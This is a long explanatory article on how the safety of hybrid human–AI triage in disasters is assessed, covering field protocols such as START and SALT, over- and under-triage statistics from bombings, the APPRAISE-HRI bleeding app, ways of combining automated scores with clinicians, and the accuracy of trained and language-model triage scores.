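# Hybrid human–AI triage in disasters and humanitarian emergencies: how its safety is assessed

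## What does triage decide, and what counts as safe when care is short?

Triage means sorting patients by how soon they need care when staff cannot treat everyone at once. Nurses do it every day as patients arrive at hospital emergency departments, and paramedics, medics and firefighters do it at scenes such as a train derailment or a bombed building. In a hybrid triage system, software scores how urgently each patient needs care, and a clinician (any doctor, nurse, paramedic or medic who makes triage decisions) confirms, changes or ignores the score. Judging whether such a system is safe requires knowing what triage is meant to achieve, which changes when care runs short, and how well people already do it without software.

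### From each patient to the whole group

Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *ELICITED*, describe ordinary emergency-department triage as working out who needs a doctor immediately, who can safely wait and what level of care each patient may need. Diagnosis comes later. A low-priority patient waits longer, which can cause harm, but the department still intends to treat everyone who stays.

A mass-casualty incident, an event with more casualties than the available responders can treat in the usual way, removes that assurance. In *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings*, the trauma surgeon Frykberg (2002) distinguishes it from a busy weekend night at a city trauma centre, when many injured people arrive together and the staff strain but cope. When staff can no longer cope, he argues, they have to treat the population rather than individuals and aim to do the most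 good for the most people.

The change is clearest in the expectant category, which covers casualties whom the responder judges unlikely to survive with the care available. Frykberg's examples include cardiac arrest, very extensive deep burns and open skull fractures with exposed brain. He sets no fixed list because the decision depends on the number of casualties, their injuries and the remaining supplies. He accepts that some people whom surgeons could possibly have saved will go untreated, so it matters a great deal who may assign the category.

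The two settings also differ in how fast triage must be. Khorram-Manesh, Nordling and colleagues (2021) point out in *A translational triage research development tool* that hospital staff can often take extra minutes to get a more precise answer. Responders in the field may be working in a place that is still dangerous, with more casualties than they can handle, so field protocols are short and crude by design.

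### One casualty through START

The best-known field protocol is START, short for Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment. A fire department and a hospital in Newport Beach, California, introduced it in 1983 (Franc, Kirkland and colleagues, 2021, *METASTART*). It assigns each casualty one of four colours: green for minor injuries, yellow for those who can wait, red for those who need immediate care, and black for the dead and those beyond help.

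Suppose a woman is lying beside a derailed carriage. These are the steps a responder takes, with the cut-offs that Khorram-Manesh and colleagues collected:

1. The responder asks everyone who can walk to move to one side, and tags them green. The woman cannot stand.
2. He checks whether she is breathing. If she were not, he would open her airway. No breath after that would mean black, and breathing that restarted would mean red. She is breathing already.
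3. He counts her breaths. More than 30 a minute would mean red. She takes 24.
4. He checks her circulation. In the original version he presses on a fingertip and times the return of colour, with more than two seconds meaning red. In cold weather he feels for a pulse at the wrist, and a missing pulse means red. Hers is there.
5. He asks her to squeeze his hand. Failure to follow a simple command would mean red. She squeezes, and he tags her yellow.

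The five steps can take well under a minute. A woman bleeding slowly into her abdomen would get the same yellow tag until her breathing quickened or her pulse faded, so responders need to repeat the assessment as casualties wait. The steps don't take into account the number of casualties or ambulances, so she would be tagged yellow whether the crash injured six people or six hundred.

SALT (Sort, Assess, Lifesaving interventions, Treatment/Transport) takes limited resources into account. A work group sponsored by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention developed it from expert opinion and research data that *Pilot test of the SALT mass casualty triage system* (2009) calls extremely limited. Responders first sort the crowd, giving priority to people who lie still or have an obvious threat to life, then to those who can wave or move with purpose, and last to those who can walk. They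 then assess people one at a time, giving quick treatment such as controlling heavy bleeding as they go. A casualty who would otherwise be red becomes grey, SALT's expectant tier, if the responder thinks survival unlikely given current resources. The Sacco Triage Method goes further, using a mathematical model in which the same vital signs can lead to different priorities in different incidents, depending on the resources available.

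The World Health Organization, Médecins Sans Frontières and the International Committee of the Red Cross developed the three-colour Interagency Integrated Triage Tool for health facilities with few staff and little equipment. It is meant for both routine use and mass-casualty incidents.

More than 70% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) to triage patients in hospital, according to *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023). It has five levels of acuity, meaning how urgently a patient needs care, with 1 the most urgent. Nurses combine vital signs with their own judgement. They assign level 1 to patients who need a life-saving intervention at once and level 2 to those at high risk, and they separate the lower levels largely by how many kinds of resource (blood tests, scans, intravenous drugs) they expect the patient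 to use. The ESI does not account for the hospital's remaining stock, so, like START, it gives the same result on an ordinary day and after an earthquake.

### Under-triage, over-triage and their denominators

Under-triage means giving a patient a lower priority than the condition warrants, and over-triage means giving a higher one. The American College of Surgeons Committee on Trauma has traditionally expected under-triage below 5% and accepted over-triage of 35%, according to EMS1's *Updated trauma triage guidelines offer a chance to re-focus on trauma*. The committee tolerates more over-triage because a missed haemorrhage can kill, while an unnecessary trip to a trauma centre mostly wastes money and staff time. Frykberg gives a higher figure, saying that about 50% over-triage is usually needed to bring dangerous under-triage down to zero.

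Such percentages are easy to misread because authors use different denominators. In the 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut, 112 people survived the blast. Nineteen had critical injuries, and another 77 went to immediate care without needing it. Frykberg divides the 77 by everyone sent to immediate care and gets 80%. Dividing by all survivors would give 69%. The choice matters far more for the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, where 31 of 597 survivors went to immediate care unnecessarily. That is 37% of those sent but only 5% of survivors. A system could therefore meet a 35% target under one definition and miss it badly under another.

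### Why over-triage can also kill

A trauma centre can normally absorb false alarms, patients wrongly triaged as critical, but in a mass-casualty incident they may fill the resuscitation bays and occupy the surgeons just when staff need to find a few dying people among many walking wounded. After bombings, only a minority of survivors are critically injured, usually about 10–20% in the large incidents Frykberg reviewed, and the lightly injured typically reach hospital first.

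The main evidence comes from terrorist bombings. *Terrorist bombings. Lessons learned from Belfast to Beirut* (Frykberg and Tepas, 1988) reviewed published accounts of 220 incidents with 3,357 casualties. Among survivors whose injury severity was recorded, 251 had critical injuries and 31 of those later died, a "critical mortality" of 12.4%. Over-triage averaged 59% and under-triage was close to zero. Critical mortality rose linearly with over-triage, which statistically accounted for about 85% of the variation between the major incidents (r² = 0.845). Frykberg's later paper repeated the analysis with ten bombings or groups of bombings and found a correlation of 0.92.

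| Bombing | Survivors | Critically injured | Over-triage | Deaths among the critically injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guildford, 1974 | 64 | 22 | 8% | 0 |
| Craigavon, 1970s | 339 | 113 | 20% | 5 (4%) |
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | 597 | 52 | 37% | 5 (10%) |
| Tower of London, 1974 | 37 | 10 | 47% | 1 (10%) |
| Buenos Aires, 1994 | 200 | 14 | 56% | 4 (29%) |
| Birmingham, 1974 | 119 | 9 | 57% | 2 (22%) |
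| Bologna, 1980 | 218 | 48 | 73.5% | 11 (23%) |
| Cu Chi, 1969 | 34 | 3 | 75% | 1 (33%) |
| Old Bailey, 1973 | 160 | 4 | 79% | 1 (25%) |
| Beirut, 1983 | 112 | 19 | 80% | 7 (37%) |

The pattern is striking, but ten data points are too few to justify Frykberg's claim that it confirms over-triage can cause deaths. The table contains only 37 deaths, and at Cu Chi or the Old Bailey one death more or fewer would have changed the rate by at least 25 percentage points. Most of the bombings also predate the 1988 paper, so the later correlation is hardly an independent check on the earlier one.

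Confounding is the bigger problem, and Frykberg himself provides much of the evidence for it. Beirut and Cu Chi were isolated military sites with little medical capacity, so everyone had to be evacuated by air or sea. Evacuating everyone counts as over-triage, but the long journey also delays treatment, which itself causes deaths. Six of the seven people who died late in Beirut had been rescued and treated more than six hours after the blast. Building collapse and bomb size also vary across the ten rows. In addition, the number of critically injured people is in the denominator of both rates, so a hospital with a stricter definition of "critical" would report more over-triage and higher critical mortality for the same patients.

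However, Frykberg cites a computer simulation of a hospital disaster plan, by Hirshberg and coworkers, in which cutting over-triage from 50% to 25% did not improve outcomes. This is compatible with the bombing data if over-triage becomes lethal only when it uses up something a critical patient needs, such as an operating table or a surgeon. The bombing data make that danger credible, but they can't be used to predict its size in the next incident, which depends on the capacity available then.

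### How well people triage without AI

Franc and colleagues pooled the research on START and found that its users put 73% of casualties in the right category (95% confidence interval 67% to 78%), over-triaged 14% and under-triaged 10%. Accuracy in individual studies ranged from 27% to 99%. It was highest for green casualties (87%), followed by black (85%), red (80%) and yellow (66%). The review gives no pooled figure for SALT but reports accuracy of 52% to 79% in recent studies. It concludes that START is not accurate enough to be a reliable disaster tool, although other protocols may be no better.

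Most of the 32 studies in the START review involved simulated patients, and 22 did not report the standard they used to judge whether a triage decision was right. The others usually used expert opinion. So the 73% figure mostly measures whether people apply the flowchart as an expert would, and it is weak evidence of whether a red tag identifies the people who will die without surgery.

Marcussen and colleagues (2023) reviewed 15 studies of live exercises with actors in *Accuracy of triage systems for mass casualty incidents in live simulations*. They found the studies too different to pool and judged every one to be at risk of bias. Although these exercises look more realistic, actors can't fake a failing pulse, so the organisers have to supply the vital signs, which saves responders the slowest part of the job. Exercises also can't reproduce the fear and noise of a real incident, and the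 reviewers suspect that this makes the more complicated protocols look better than they are. Exercises do give a rough idea of how well different responders can use simple tools. In the field test reported in *The Ten Second Triage Tool*, ambulance crews, police and firefighters using that tool put 80.3% of casualties in the correct category, against 79.3% for ambulance crews using a rival protocol called MITT. With the Ten Second Triage Tool, firefighters scored 70% in their only run, and ambulance crews scored between 86% and 89% in theirs.

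Triage is harder with real patients. *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents* describes a 2015 American study of START in 100 trauma patients, with overall under-triage of 33%. For the red category, START's sensitivity (the share of true emergencies that it flagged) was under 14%. *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel* reports that, after a real train crash, Kahn and colleagues found that START caught every truly red casualty but over-triaged many others. The confidence interval for that 100% sensitivity ran from 16% to 100%, which corresponds to about two red patients. When one casualty turned out to be sicker than another, the sicker one had an 81% chance of having received the higher tag, so START ranked casualties fairly well even though it often put them in the wrong category.

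There is much better data on hospital triage. Sax and colleagues examined 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 emergency departments in Northern California from 2016 to 2020. They wrote rules that compare the ESI level a nurse assigned with what happened to the patient afterwards. A patient at level 3 who then needed a critical drug or a ventilator counts as under-triaged, and a patient at level 2 or 3 who used fewer than two kinds of resource counts as over-triaged. When clinicians checked 200 records without seeing how the rules had classified them, they agreed with the rules 96% of the time. On this measure, 32.2% of visits were mistriaged, with 28.9% over-triaged and 3.3% under-triaged.

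The 3.3% under-triage rate does not show that triage met the trauma target of 5%, because Sax and colleagues divided by all visits, and most people who come to an emergency department are not critically ill. Nurses had assigned level 1 or 2 to only 65.9% of patients who later needed a critical intervention, so about a third of the sickest patients started in the middle or at the bottom of the queue. After adjustment for other factors, Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than White patients, and people taking insulin or similar diabetes drugs had a 30% higher risk than those who did not.

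These figures are unfair to the nurses in that the rules use hindsight, which a nurse with two minutes and a set of vital signs does not have. Only about a third of the under-triaged visits, and a quarter of the over-triaged ones, met the researchers' stricter definition of a meaningful error. The researchers did not measure whether anyone came to harm, and they studied version 4 of the ESI, which version 5 has since replaced.

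Another weakness is that two experienced nurses can place the same patient at different levels. Sax and colleagues cite several earlier studies linking the ESI's reliance on judgement to lower agreement between raters. In their own data, the rate of under-triage varied threefold between the 21 hospitals, which is an indirect sign of such disagreement. Differences between patients may explain some of that variation, though all the departments belonged to one health system and used the same scale.

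### What a safety claim has to be compared with

A claim that a hybrid triage system is safe needs a comparison with unaided clinicians on the same patients, with error rates calculated over the same denominator. Human triage is fallible enough that a flawed system could still improve on it. But nurses in Northern California under-triaged 3% of all arrivals while missing a third of the critically ill, so a developer who advertises 3% under-triage across all arrivals has only matched them.

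The claim also needs a comparison with a paper protocol, because in a disaster the realistic alternative to software is a responder using a triage card. Some of the benefit of electronic triage may have nothing to do with AI. Franc and colleagues mention a trial with 1,491 emergency patients in which accuracy rose from 75.4% to 92.7% after hospitals introduced an electronic version of an existing Canadian triage scale. They also mention a study comparing electronic and manual methods that found no significant improvement. If a learned score does better than a nurse's unaided memory but no better than a well-designed checklist, a clinic with unreliable electricity is better off with the checklist.

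Almost all the good data come from emergency departments that expected to treat everyone, where rating 29% of patients as sicker than they were mostly meant longer queues. A field hospital with two operating tables and forty casualties cannot tolerate that much overtriage, and it may have to use an expectant category, which the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) lacks. A safety test therefore has to include the staff, beds and supplies that would be available, and measure outcomes for the patients who wait as well as those treated first.

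## How do hybrid systems combine automated scores with clinicians' judgement?

A hybrid triage system combines an automated score with a procedure for using it, and a fault in either can give a patient the wrong priority. The software can underestimate a patient's risk even when the readings are accurate. A clinician can accept a score that her own examination contradicts, or overrule a correct one. How often each error happens depends partly on what information the score uses and partly on whether the clinician sees it before or after making her own judgement.

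### Fixed rules, trained models and language models

The simplest automated scores apply fixed rules to vital signs. The shock index, for example, is heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two blood pressure figures). A casualty with a pulse of 120 and a systolic pressure of 80 has an index of 1.5, and a rule might raise an alarm at 1.4 or above. A medic can check this yes-or-no result by hand. If nobody can measure the casualty's blood pressure, the index can't be calculated, and the medic can see that it is missing.

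Other fixed rules add up points. The score in *The revised Canadian Bleeding (CAN-BLEED) score for risk stratification* counts low blood pressure, a fast pulse, a penetrating wound, visible bleeding, an unstable pelvis, high blood lactate, and signs of internal bleeding on ultrasound or a CT scan. Its developers chose the items by statistical analysis of past patients, but the points don't change after that. A missing item is easy to overlook in a score like this. If a team without an ultrasound machine leaves that line blank, the patient gets zero points for it, as if the scan were clear, and the lower total looks reassuring.

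A trained model is a formula fitted to the records of past patients. The developers choose the inputs and the outcome, and a computer finds the weights that best separate patients who had the outcome from those who did not. The output is usually a number between 0 and 1, which the developers may divide into levels. The model in AABB's *AI Model May Help Identify Trauma Patients Requiring Prehospital Transfusion* (2026) predicts who will need blood, using vital signs, the injuries and their cause, and whether the patient takes blood thinners. Its AUROC in patients from outside the training data was about 0.87, meaning that a random patient who needed blood had about an 87% chance of scoring higher than a random patient who did not. *Advancements in smart healthcare in emergency trauma care* describes another model, which uses data from the first 15 minutes of care to predict life-saving interventions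 of any kind, so its scores are not interchangeable with those of the transfusion model.

An ordinary regression formula cannot produce a score if one of its inputs is missing. Filling the gap with an average value is risky, because a blood pressure cuff may fail when the pressure is very low. Liu, Khitrov and colleagues (2015), in *Automated Analysis of Vital Signs to Identify Patients With Substantial Bleeding*, used a different approach in a system they tested on trauma patients in helicopters. They fitted several regressions to different combinations of heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure, and averaged the results. If a reading was missing or unreliable, the software averaged only the regressions that didn't need it. The crew would still get a score, although it would be based on less information.

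Their study also compared the trained system with fixed rules on the same patients. Among those who went on to receive nine or more units of red blood cells, the trained system flagged 76% (95% confidence interval 59% to 89%), a shock index of 1.4 or higher flagged 59%, and a systolic pressure below 90 flagged 50%. False-alarm rates were similar, at 13%, 12% and 10% respectively of patients who received no blood. Part of the system's advantage may come from its use of repeated readings. It recalculated the score every two minutes from all the readings so far and raised an alarm only when the accumulated scores fitted a bleeding patient much better than a non-bleeding one. This reduces false alarms caused by brief pain or a dose of medication, but adds some delay.

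Language models can take a nurse's note or a transcript of a phone call as input and produce either a probability for each acuity level or a written recommendation. They can use facts that no monitor records, such as a bruise across the abdomen from a seat belt. Missing information is harder to spot than in a formula, because a note doesn't show which questions the nurse forgot to ask. For example, a model can return a level for "alert, talking, stomach sore" even if nobody has taken the patient's blood pressure. Developers can guard against this by making the software check for required facts before it answers.

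### APPRAISE-HRI from monitor to risk level

The US Army's APPRAISE-Hemorrhage Risk Index (APPRAISE-HRI) is an Android app that estimates whether an injured person is bleeding. It uses a trained model simple enough to follow from start to finish. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the app for military use in April 2024.

*Vital Signs* (Lagasse, 2024) reports that collecting and cleaning the data took far longer than fitting the model. Army researchers gathered heart rates and blood pressures from 2,688 trauma patients on air ambulances in Houston and Boston and in a Boston emergency department. They excluded 1,029 patients and filtered out impossible values and errors introduced by the stress of flight, which left 1,659 patients with 540 hours of readings. *APPRAISE-HRI* (2023) counted 198 of these patients as haemorrhage cases because they had a documented bleeding injury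 and received at least one unit of red blood cells within 24 hours of admission. The score therefore measures how closely a casualty resembles people who later received blood. Someone who bled to death before a transfusion would not count as a case.

In use, the app receives heart rate and blood pressure by Bluetooth from a ZOLL Propaq M, the only monitor it currently supports. Its first module discards unreliable readings and checks that enough recent ones remain. The second takes the heart rate and the pulse pressure, which is the systolic pressure minus the lower, diastolic one, and puts them into a linear regression. In its most basic form such a regression is:

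score = a + b × heart rate + c × pulse pressure

The computer fits a, b and c to the training patients' data. Blood loss tends to speed up the heart and narrow the pulse pressure, so either change should raise the score. A third module converts the score, which runs from 0 to 1, into level I (low risk), II (average) or III (high). The app shows the level beside the vital signs and recalculates it every minute.

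The FDA's clearance summary, which Innolitics reproduces, does not specify what the screen shows when too few readings pass the first module's checks. This matters because a medic could mistake a level from ten minutes ago for a current one.

For the clearance, the Army tested the finished algorithm on 5,895 new patients from nine sites. An independent statistician analysed the blinded data, according to MRDC's *APPRAISE Lands Publication in New England's Top Medical Journal* (2025). The table uses the first level the app gave each patient.

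| Level | Bleeding patients | Other patients | Likelihood ratio | Share of patients at this level who were bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (low) | 25 (5%) | 1,347 (25%) | 0.18 | 2% |
| II (average) | 257 (47%) | 3,631 (68%) | 0.70 | 7% |
| III (high) | 261 (48%) | 374 (7%) | 6.88 | 41% |
| All | 543 | 5,352 | | 9% |

A level's likelihood ratio is the share of bleeding patients placed at that level divided by the share of non-bleeding patients placed there. Multiplying the odds of bleeding before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. In the validation study, the odds started at 543 to 5,352, or about 0.10, and a level III result raised them to 0.70, a probability of 41%. If 30% of the casualties from a bombing were bleeding and the ratios stayed the same, level III would mean a 75% chance of bleeding. Level I would still appear on the screen as "low", but it would mean a 7%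 chance, about four times as high as in the validation study.

Level III is useful evidence of bleeding, but 52% of the bleeding patients started at level I or II. Level II gives almost no information about bleeding, and two-thirds of all patients started there. Some of the bleeding patients may have moved up later, but the table includes only first readings. According to the clearance summary, results were also less consistent for haemorrhage from penetrating wounds, mainly because the study included few of them. This is a weakness in an app for soldiers, who are likely to have bullet and fragment wounds.

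The Army ran a usability study in which medics said they found the app easy to use and interpreted its output correctly, but it did not compare their decisions with and without the app. Under the FDA's wording, the app may identify casualties who need "immediate attention and emergency evacuation", but it is "not intended to diagnose or direct treatment". Under the regulatory definition in RegDataLab's *510(k) K233249*, clinicians use such devices alongside other monitoring and patient information. None of this covers what a medic should do when her own examination conflicts with the app's output.

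### Four ways of joining score and clinician

In the earlier derailment example, a responder using START gave a yellow tag to a woman who was bleeding slowly into her abdomen. A medic now attaches a monitor, which shows a pulse of 88 and a blood pressure of 122 over 78, and the app puts her at level II. The readings are accurate, but *Noninvasive monitoring of simulated hemorrhage and whole blood resuscitation* (2022) explains that vital signs are unreliable early indicators of blood loss because the body compensates for it.

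When the software scores patients first and the clinician then adjusts the score, a medic might see "average risk" before she examines a patient. She can still find a rigid abdomen and change the tag to red. Whether she does depends on how thoroughly she examines a patient the software has not flagged while thirty others wait. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) describes triage nurses using an AI tool of this general kind in a working department.

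Alternatively, the medic and the app can judge independently. The medic records her own colour before seeing the app's level, and a senior colleague reviews any disagreements. If the app assigns level II but she records red because of the rigid abdomen, the colleague reviews the case and may order an ultrasound. If she also misses the rigid abdomen and records yellow, her error matches the app's, so the colleague doesn't review the case.

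A second opinion protects patients more when the medic and the app tend to miss different people. Suppose medics miss 20% of bleeding patients and the app misses 52%, the share it placed below level III in the validation study. If their errors were unrelated, about 10% of bleeding patients would be missed by both. But a medic who relies on pulse and blood pressure will tend to miss the same people as the app, and in the worst case the app misses everyone she misses and adds nothing. Her time is better spent on evidence the app lacks, such as pain, pallor and the state of the carriage. The review also takes up a senior clinician's time, which may be the scarcest resource at the scene.

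In a less demanding arrangement, the clinician decides and the software issues an alert only when it detects a likely error. A yellow tag and level II do not conflict, so the woman's bleed causes no alert at first. If she stays on the monitor, her pulse may climb and her pulse pressure narrow until she reaches level III, when the software can alert the medic that the yellow tag looks too low. This alert comes late, but a busy medic might otherwise not have returned to her at all. Until then, the medic may take the lack of an alert as a sign that the tag is correct. If the software also issues alerts for over-triage, it could wrongly flag a red tag that a medic had correctly given the woman after examining her. Restricting alerts to suspected under-triage would avoid that, but it would not reduce the false alarms that fill operating theatres in a mass-casualty incident.

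Software can also sort the easy cases itself and pass the rest to a clinician, which is called deferral. Nobody has cleared APPRAISE-HRI for this, but if level III patients in its validation data had gone straight to the front and level I patients straight to a waiting area, the app would have settled 34% of cases, leaving clinicians more time for the others. The woman is at level II, so a medic would examine her and might find the bleed. If she had been at level I, like 25 of the bleeding patients in the study, she would have gone to the waiting area without an examination. Those 25 were only 2% of the level I group, and the developers would have to decide whether the time saved justifies that risk.

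These arrangements divide the work differently, but none of them adds information about the bleed beyond what the medic and the monitor have already picked up, whereas a better sensor might. Uniformed Services University's *New Artificial Intelligence Tool Predicts Hemorrhagic Shock for Injured Warfighters* (2026) describes compensatory reserve measurement, a continuous index of the body's remaining capacity to offset blood loss. The review *Artificial intelligence in trauma care* reports that a similar index, which software derives from the shape of the arterial pulse wave, reveals trouble earlier than standard vital signs do, but that such systems still need prospective validation. With such an index, the woman might have scored high while her blood pressure was still normal, which would have given all four arrangements a better chance of catching her.

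### What physicians changed in ACT and ADJUST

The best data here on clinicians revising a structured score come from a study that did not use AI. *ACT and ADJUST* examined 53,651 consecutive emergency department visits. A nurse first assigned a category using the Acuity Categorization Tool (ACT), a structured score.

A physician then reassessed the patient in a step called Adaptive Judgment of Urgency and Streaming (ADJUST), considering the clinical picture and how the department was coping, and could move the patient to a higher or lower category. The researchers then checked the records to see which assessment, the initial one or the physician's, had put patients who later went to intensive care in the top category, red.

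| | Nurse's score (ACT) | Physician's reassessment (ADJUST) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for intensive care | 81.2% | 68.6% |
| False-alarm rate | 14.1% | 4.0% |

Physicians downgraded 45.3% of the nurses' classifications and upgraded 3.6%. Among visits with complete documentation, they downgraded 20.9% of the intensive-care patients whom nurses had marked red.

Only 409 patients went to intensive care. If the percentages hold for all 53,651 visits, the physicians reduced the number of false reds (patients triaged red who did not go to intensive care) by roughly 5,400 and the number of true reds by about 50, a ratio of about a hundred to one. That looks like a poor trade in a department with spare beds, but it might be a good one where there are two operating tables and a long queue. If the rules had allowed physicians only to upgrade patients, the department would have kept every true red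 that the nurses found, along with about 7,500 false ones.

The study tests what happens when physicians add their judgement to a score. It does not test AI, and physicians may treat a nurse's category quite differently from a number on a screen. Intensive-care transfer is also an imperfect standard, because the same physicians may have influenced who was transferred, and a patient who improved after early treatment may never have needed a transfer. The sickest patients often had incomplete records because staff treated them before finishing the paperwork. The researchers calculated sensitivity, specificity and reclassification, none of which shows whether the downgraded patients came to harm.

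Physicians changed nearly half of the classifications. If a disaster team disagreed with the system that often, it could not send every disputed case to a senior colleague. It would have to limit reviews to large disagreements, or to those in which either the clinician or the system assigns red.

### An emergency-call system and a proposed wearable platform

Triage can begin before any clinician reaches the scene. *Designing a Human-in-the-Loop AI System for Incident Consolidation and Severity-Aware Triage* (Dursunoğlu, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026), presented at the crisis information systems conference ISCRAM, describes a system for emergency call centres. The software transcribes each call and estimates the severity of the emergency from the text. It also groups calls with similar locations and content, so that fifty reports of one collapsed building can appear as a single incident. The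 operator sees the results on a map and makes the decision.

The researchers have run a first technical evaluation on synthetic calls. They report that, under a simulated surge, classification was promising and calibration was good, meaning that the stated probabilities matched how often the software was right. They have yet to compare the system with simpler methods, study operators using it or validate it in the field. Synthetic calls can reasonably test whether the parts work together, but they are weak evidence of how the system would handle frightened callers and background noise such as sirens. The grouping of calls also needs its own test. If the woman by the railway phones to say that her stomach hurts, the software could group her call with the hundreds about the derailment, and an operator who reads only the summary would not learn about her.

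The wearable-sensor platform in Alnuaimi (2025), *Integrating Wearable Sensor Data With an AI-Based, Protocol-Flexible Triage Platform*, is still a design, intended for military use. Its reported results are projections of at least 30% faster triage and at least 85% agreement with experts. Sensors on each soldier would send heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen through an encrypted connection to a triage engine. A trained model would compute a severity score from 0 to 1, and a file containing the medic's chosen protocol, such as START or SALT, would turn the score into a colour. The medic would see the colour on a phone, and commanders would follow all the casualties on a map.

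Fixed rules would override the model in some cases, so that an oxygen saturation below 85%, for instance, would always mean red. Alnuaimi expects such rules to ensure that the system never misses critical cases, which is too optimistic. The woman with the hidden bleed could have a saturation of 98% and trigger no rule. The platform would also flag impossible readings, such as a saturation of 500%, and prompt users to measure again. That check would not catch a false but plausible reading of 84% from a loose sensor, which would cause a healthy soldier to be classified as red.

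### Working without a network, power or records

Disasters often disrupt infrastructure that software needs, such as network connections. During an outage, Alnuaimi's design would store readings on the device and send them once the connection returned, which would keep the record complete. But the model would run on remote servers, so until then the medic would have no new scores to help decide whom to treat. Alnuaimi acknowledges this dependence on a connection and suggests that some users may need to run the model on their own hardware.

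APPRAISE-HRI needs less equipment and patient information than some other scores. The calculation runs on an Android device, the monitor connects by Bluetooth, and the formula uses no medical history, so the app can score an unconscious patient whose history is unknown. It does need a particular monitor and charged batteries. A medic with one monitor and forty casualties would have to choose whom to connect, which is itself a triage decision, and would lose the minute-by-minute updates on that patient whenever she moved the monitor to someone else. The transfusion model that AABB describes takes account of blood thinners, which an unconscious patient cannot report, and CAN-BLEED includes a CT scan and a lactate test.

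Emergency medical teams, health professionals who travel to disasters and often work in tents, face all these shortages at once. *The Emergency Medical Team Operating System* (Gaebel, Schreiber and Neumuth, 2024) describes a patient record system for them. It runs on the team's own modest hardware over a local network, because disaster sites may have no internet access. Staff open it in a browser on a laptop, tablet or phone. Power comes from generators, and fuel may run short, so the software has to use little electricity. The developers also expect voice dictation to work poorly in a loud field hospital, and any triage system that relies on speech could have the same problem.

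Gaebel and colleagues describe a system that stores each patient's triage category but does not calculate it. They propose later adding AI triage, which would compare each new patient with earlier ones and suggest a category. There is little data for such a model because field hospitals have mostly kept records on paper, and the developers expect to need several missions in different kinds of disaster to collect enough. Until then, teams will have to triage by their existing protocols, and they will need a paper copy of each patient's category for when the generator is off.

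## How accurate are automated triage scores, and for whom do they fail?

Researchers have tested automated triage scores on hospital records and written cases, while disaster exercises have mostly tested the people doing triage. The results aren't interchangeable. Hospital records contain measurements from real patients, but usually from routine days in well-equipped departments. Written cases can cover events such as bombings, though they include only the facts the writer chose. Reported accuracy also depends on what researchers treat as the right answer, which may be a nurse's decision, an expert's opinion or the patient's later outcome.

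### What the 2026 reviews found

Most of the evidence comes from hospital records. *Hybrid Machine Learning Architectures for Emergency Triage* (Ullah, Ramasamy and Rajendran, 2026) reviewed 25 studies covering about 4.8 million emergency visits. Its "hybrid" models combine nurses' free-text notes with measurements such as vital signs, so the results don't show how well clinicians and software work together. Combining notes and measurements raised the AUROC by a median of 0.071. The gain was 0.036 for simple outcomes such as a fast heart rate, which the measurements already contain, and 0.111 for conditions such as sepsis, where it helps to know that a fever has been getting worse for three days.

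These gains are somewhat uncertain because Ullah and colleagues state that all 25 studies reported an AUROC both with and without the combination, but also that 64% of them did not report the comparison explicitly. If the second statement is right, only nine studies gave the figures directly.

AUROC also measures only how well a model ranks patients. A model that doubled everyone's true risk would still rank them correctly, but it would mislead a clinician who acts on any risk above 20%. Checking for this requires calibration data, which only three of the 25 studies reported. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.089 to 0.142. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Whether these scores are good, as Ullah and colleagues call them, depends on how common the event was. If 10% of patients have the outcome,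 a program that assigns everyone a 10% risk gets a Brier score of 0.09, about the same as the best of the three models, without distinguishing between any two patients.

Only three of the 25 studies tested their models on patients from other hospitals or regions. Six used patients from a later period, and the other 16 used only internal validation, such as a random split of a hospital's own data. None reported live clinical use with measured patient outcomes.

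AI for disaster medicine has been tested even less. Peralta, Msheik and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Disaster Medicine*, found 168 studies. Thirteen reported external or real-case validation, two reported prospective real-world validation, and 34 reported no validation. Only ten studies were about mass-casualty incidents, while many of the others dealt with pandemics, logistics or early warning.

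*Artificial Intelligence in emergency department triage* (Souza, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) is more positive about accuracy. It concludes from 19 studies that trained models consistently predicted outcomes better than traditional triage systems. However, three of the 19 were themselves systematic reviews, so some evidence may be counted twice. A model trained to predict intensive-care admission also has a built-in advantage at that task over a scale that nurses use to decide the order in which patients are seen. Souza and colleagues judge that many current tools are not yet reliable enough for safe large-scale use.

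### Hospital records and the nurse's label

Language models that run on a hospital's own computers could suit a field hospital with no internet connection. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested several on records from a US children's hospital. In the main experiment, a model summarized the triage record and then assigned an ESI level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The researchers treated the triage nurse's original level as the correct answer.

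Scores from Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model with about seven billion parameters, differed from the nurse's in 51.7% of 353 cases. The researchers then trained it further on the hospital's other visits, in ten batches of about 11,700. Disagreement was lowest after six or seven batches (roughly 70,000 to 82,000 visits), at 25.9%, with 13.4% under-triage and 12.5% over-triage. GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model without that training, differed from the nurse in 57% of cases, mostly through over-triage. The local data may matter more than the type of model, since BERT, an older and far smaller language model, differed in 29.3% of cases after training on the task, only about 12 more children than the best Qwen model.

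The test was easier than real triage because the researchers chose cases with complete notes and left out children who went straight to resuscitation or had mainly psychiatric problems. They also seem to have picked the best of ten training stages by comparing results on the same 353 cases, which would slightly inflate the final figure.

The published rates make it hard to judge how common the most dangerous errors are. The tuned model gave a lower priority to about 22 children whom nurses had put at level 2, the high-risk group. Aljohani and colleagues report this as 6.3% of all cases, but if a fifth of the children were at level 2, the model would have given too low a priority to almost a third of that group.

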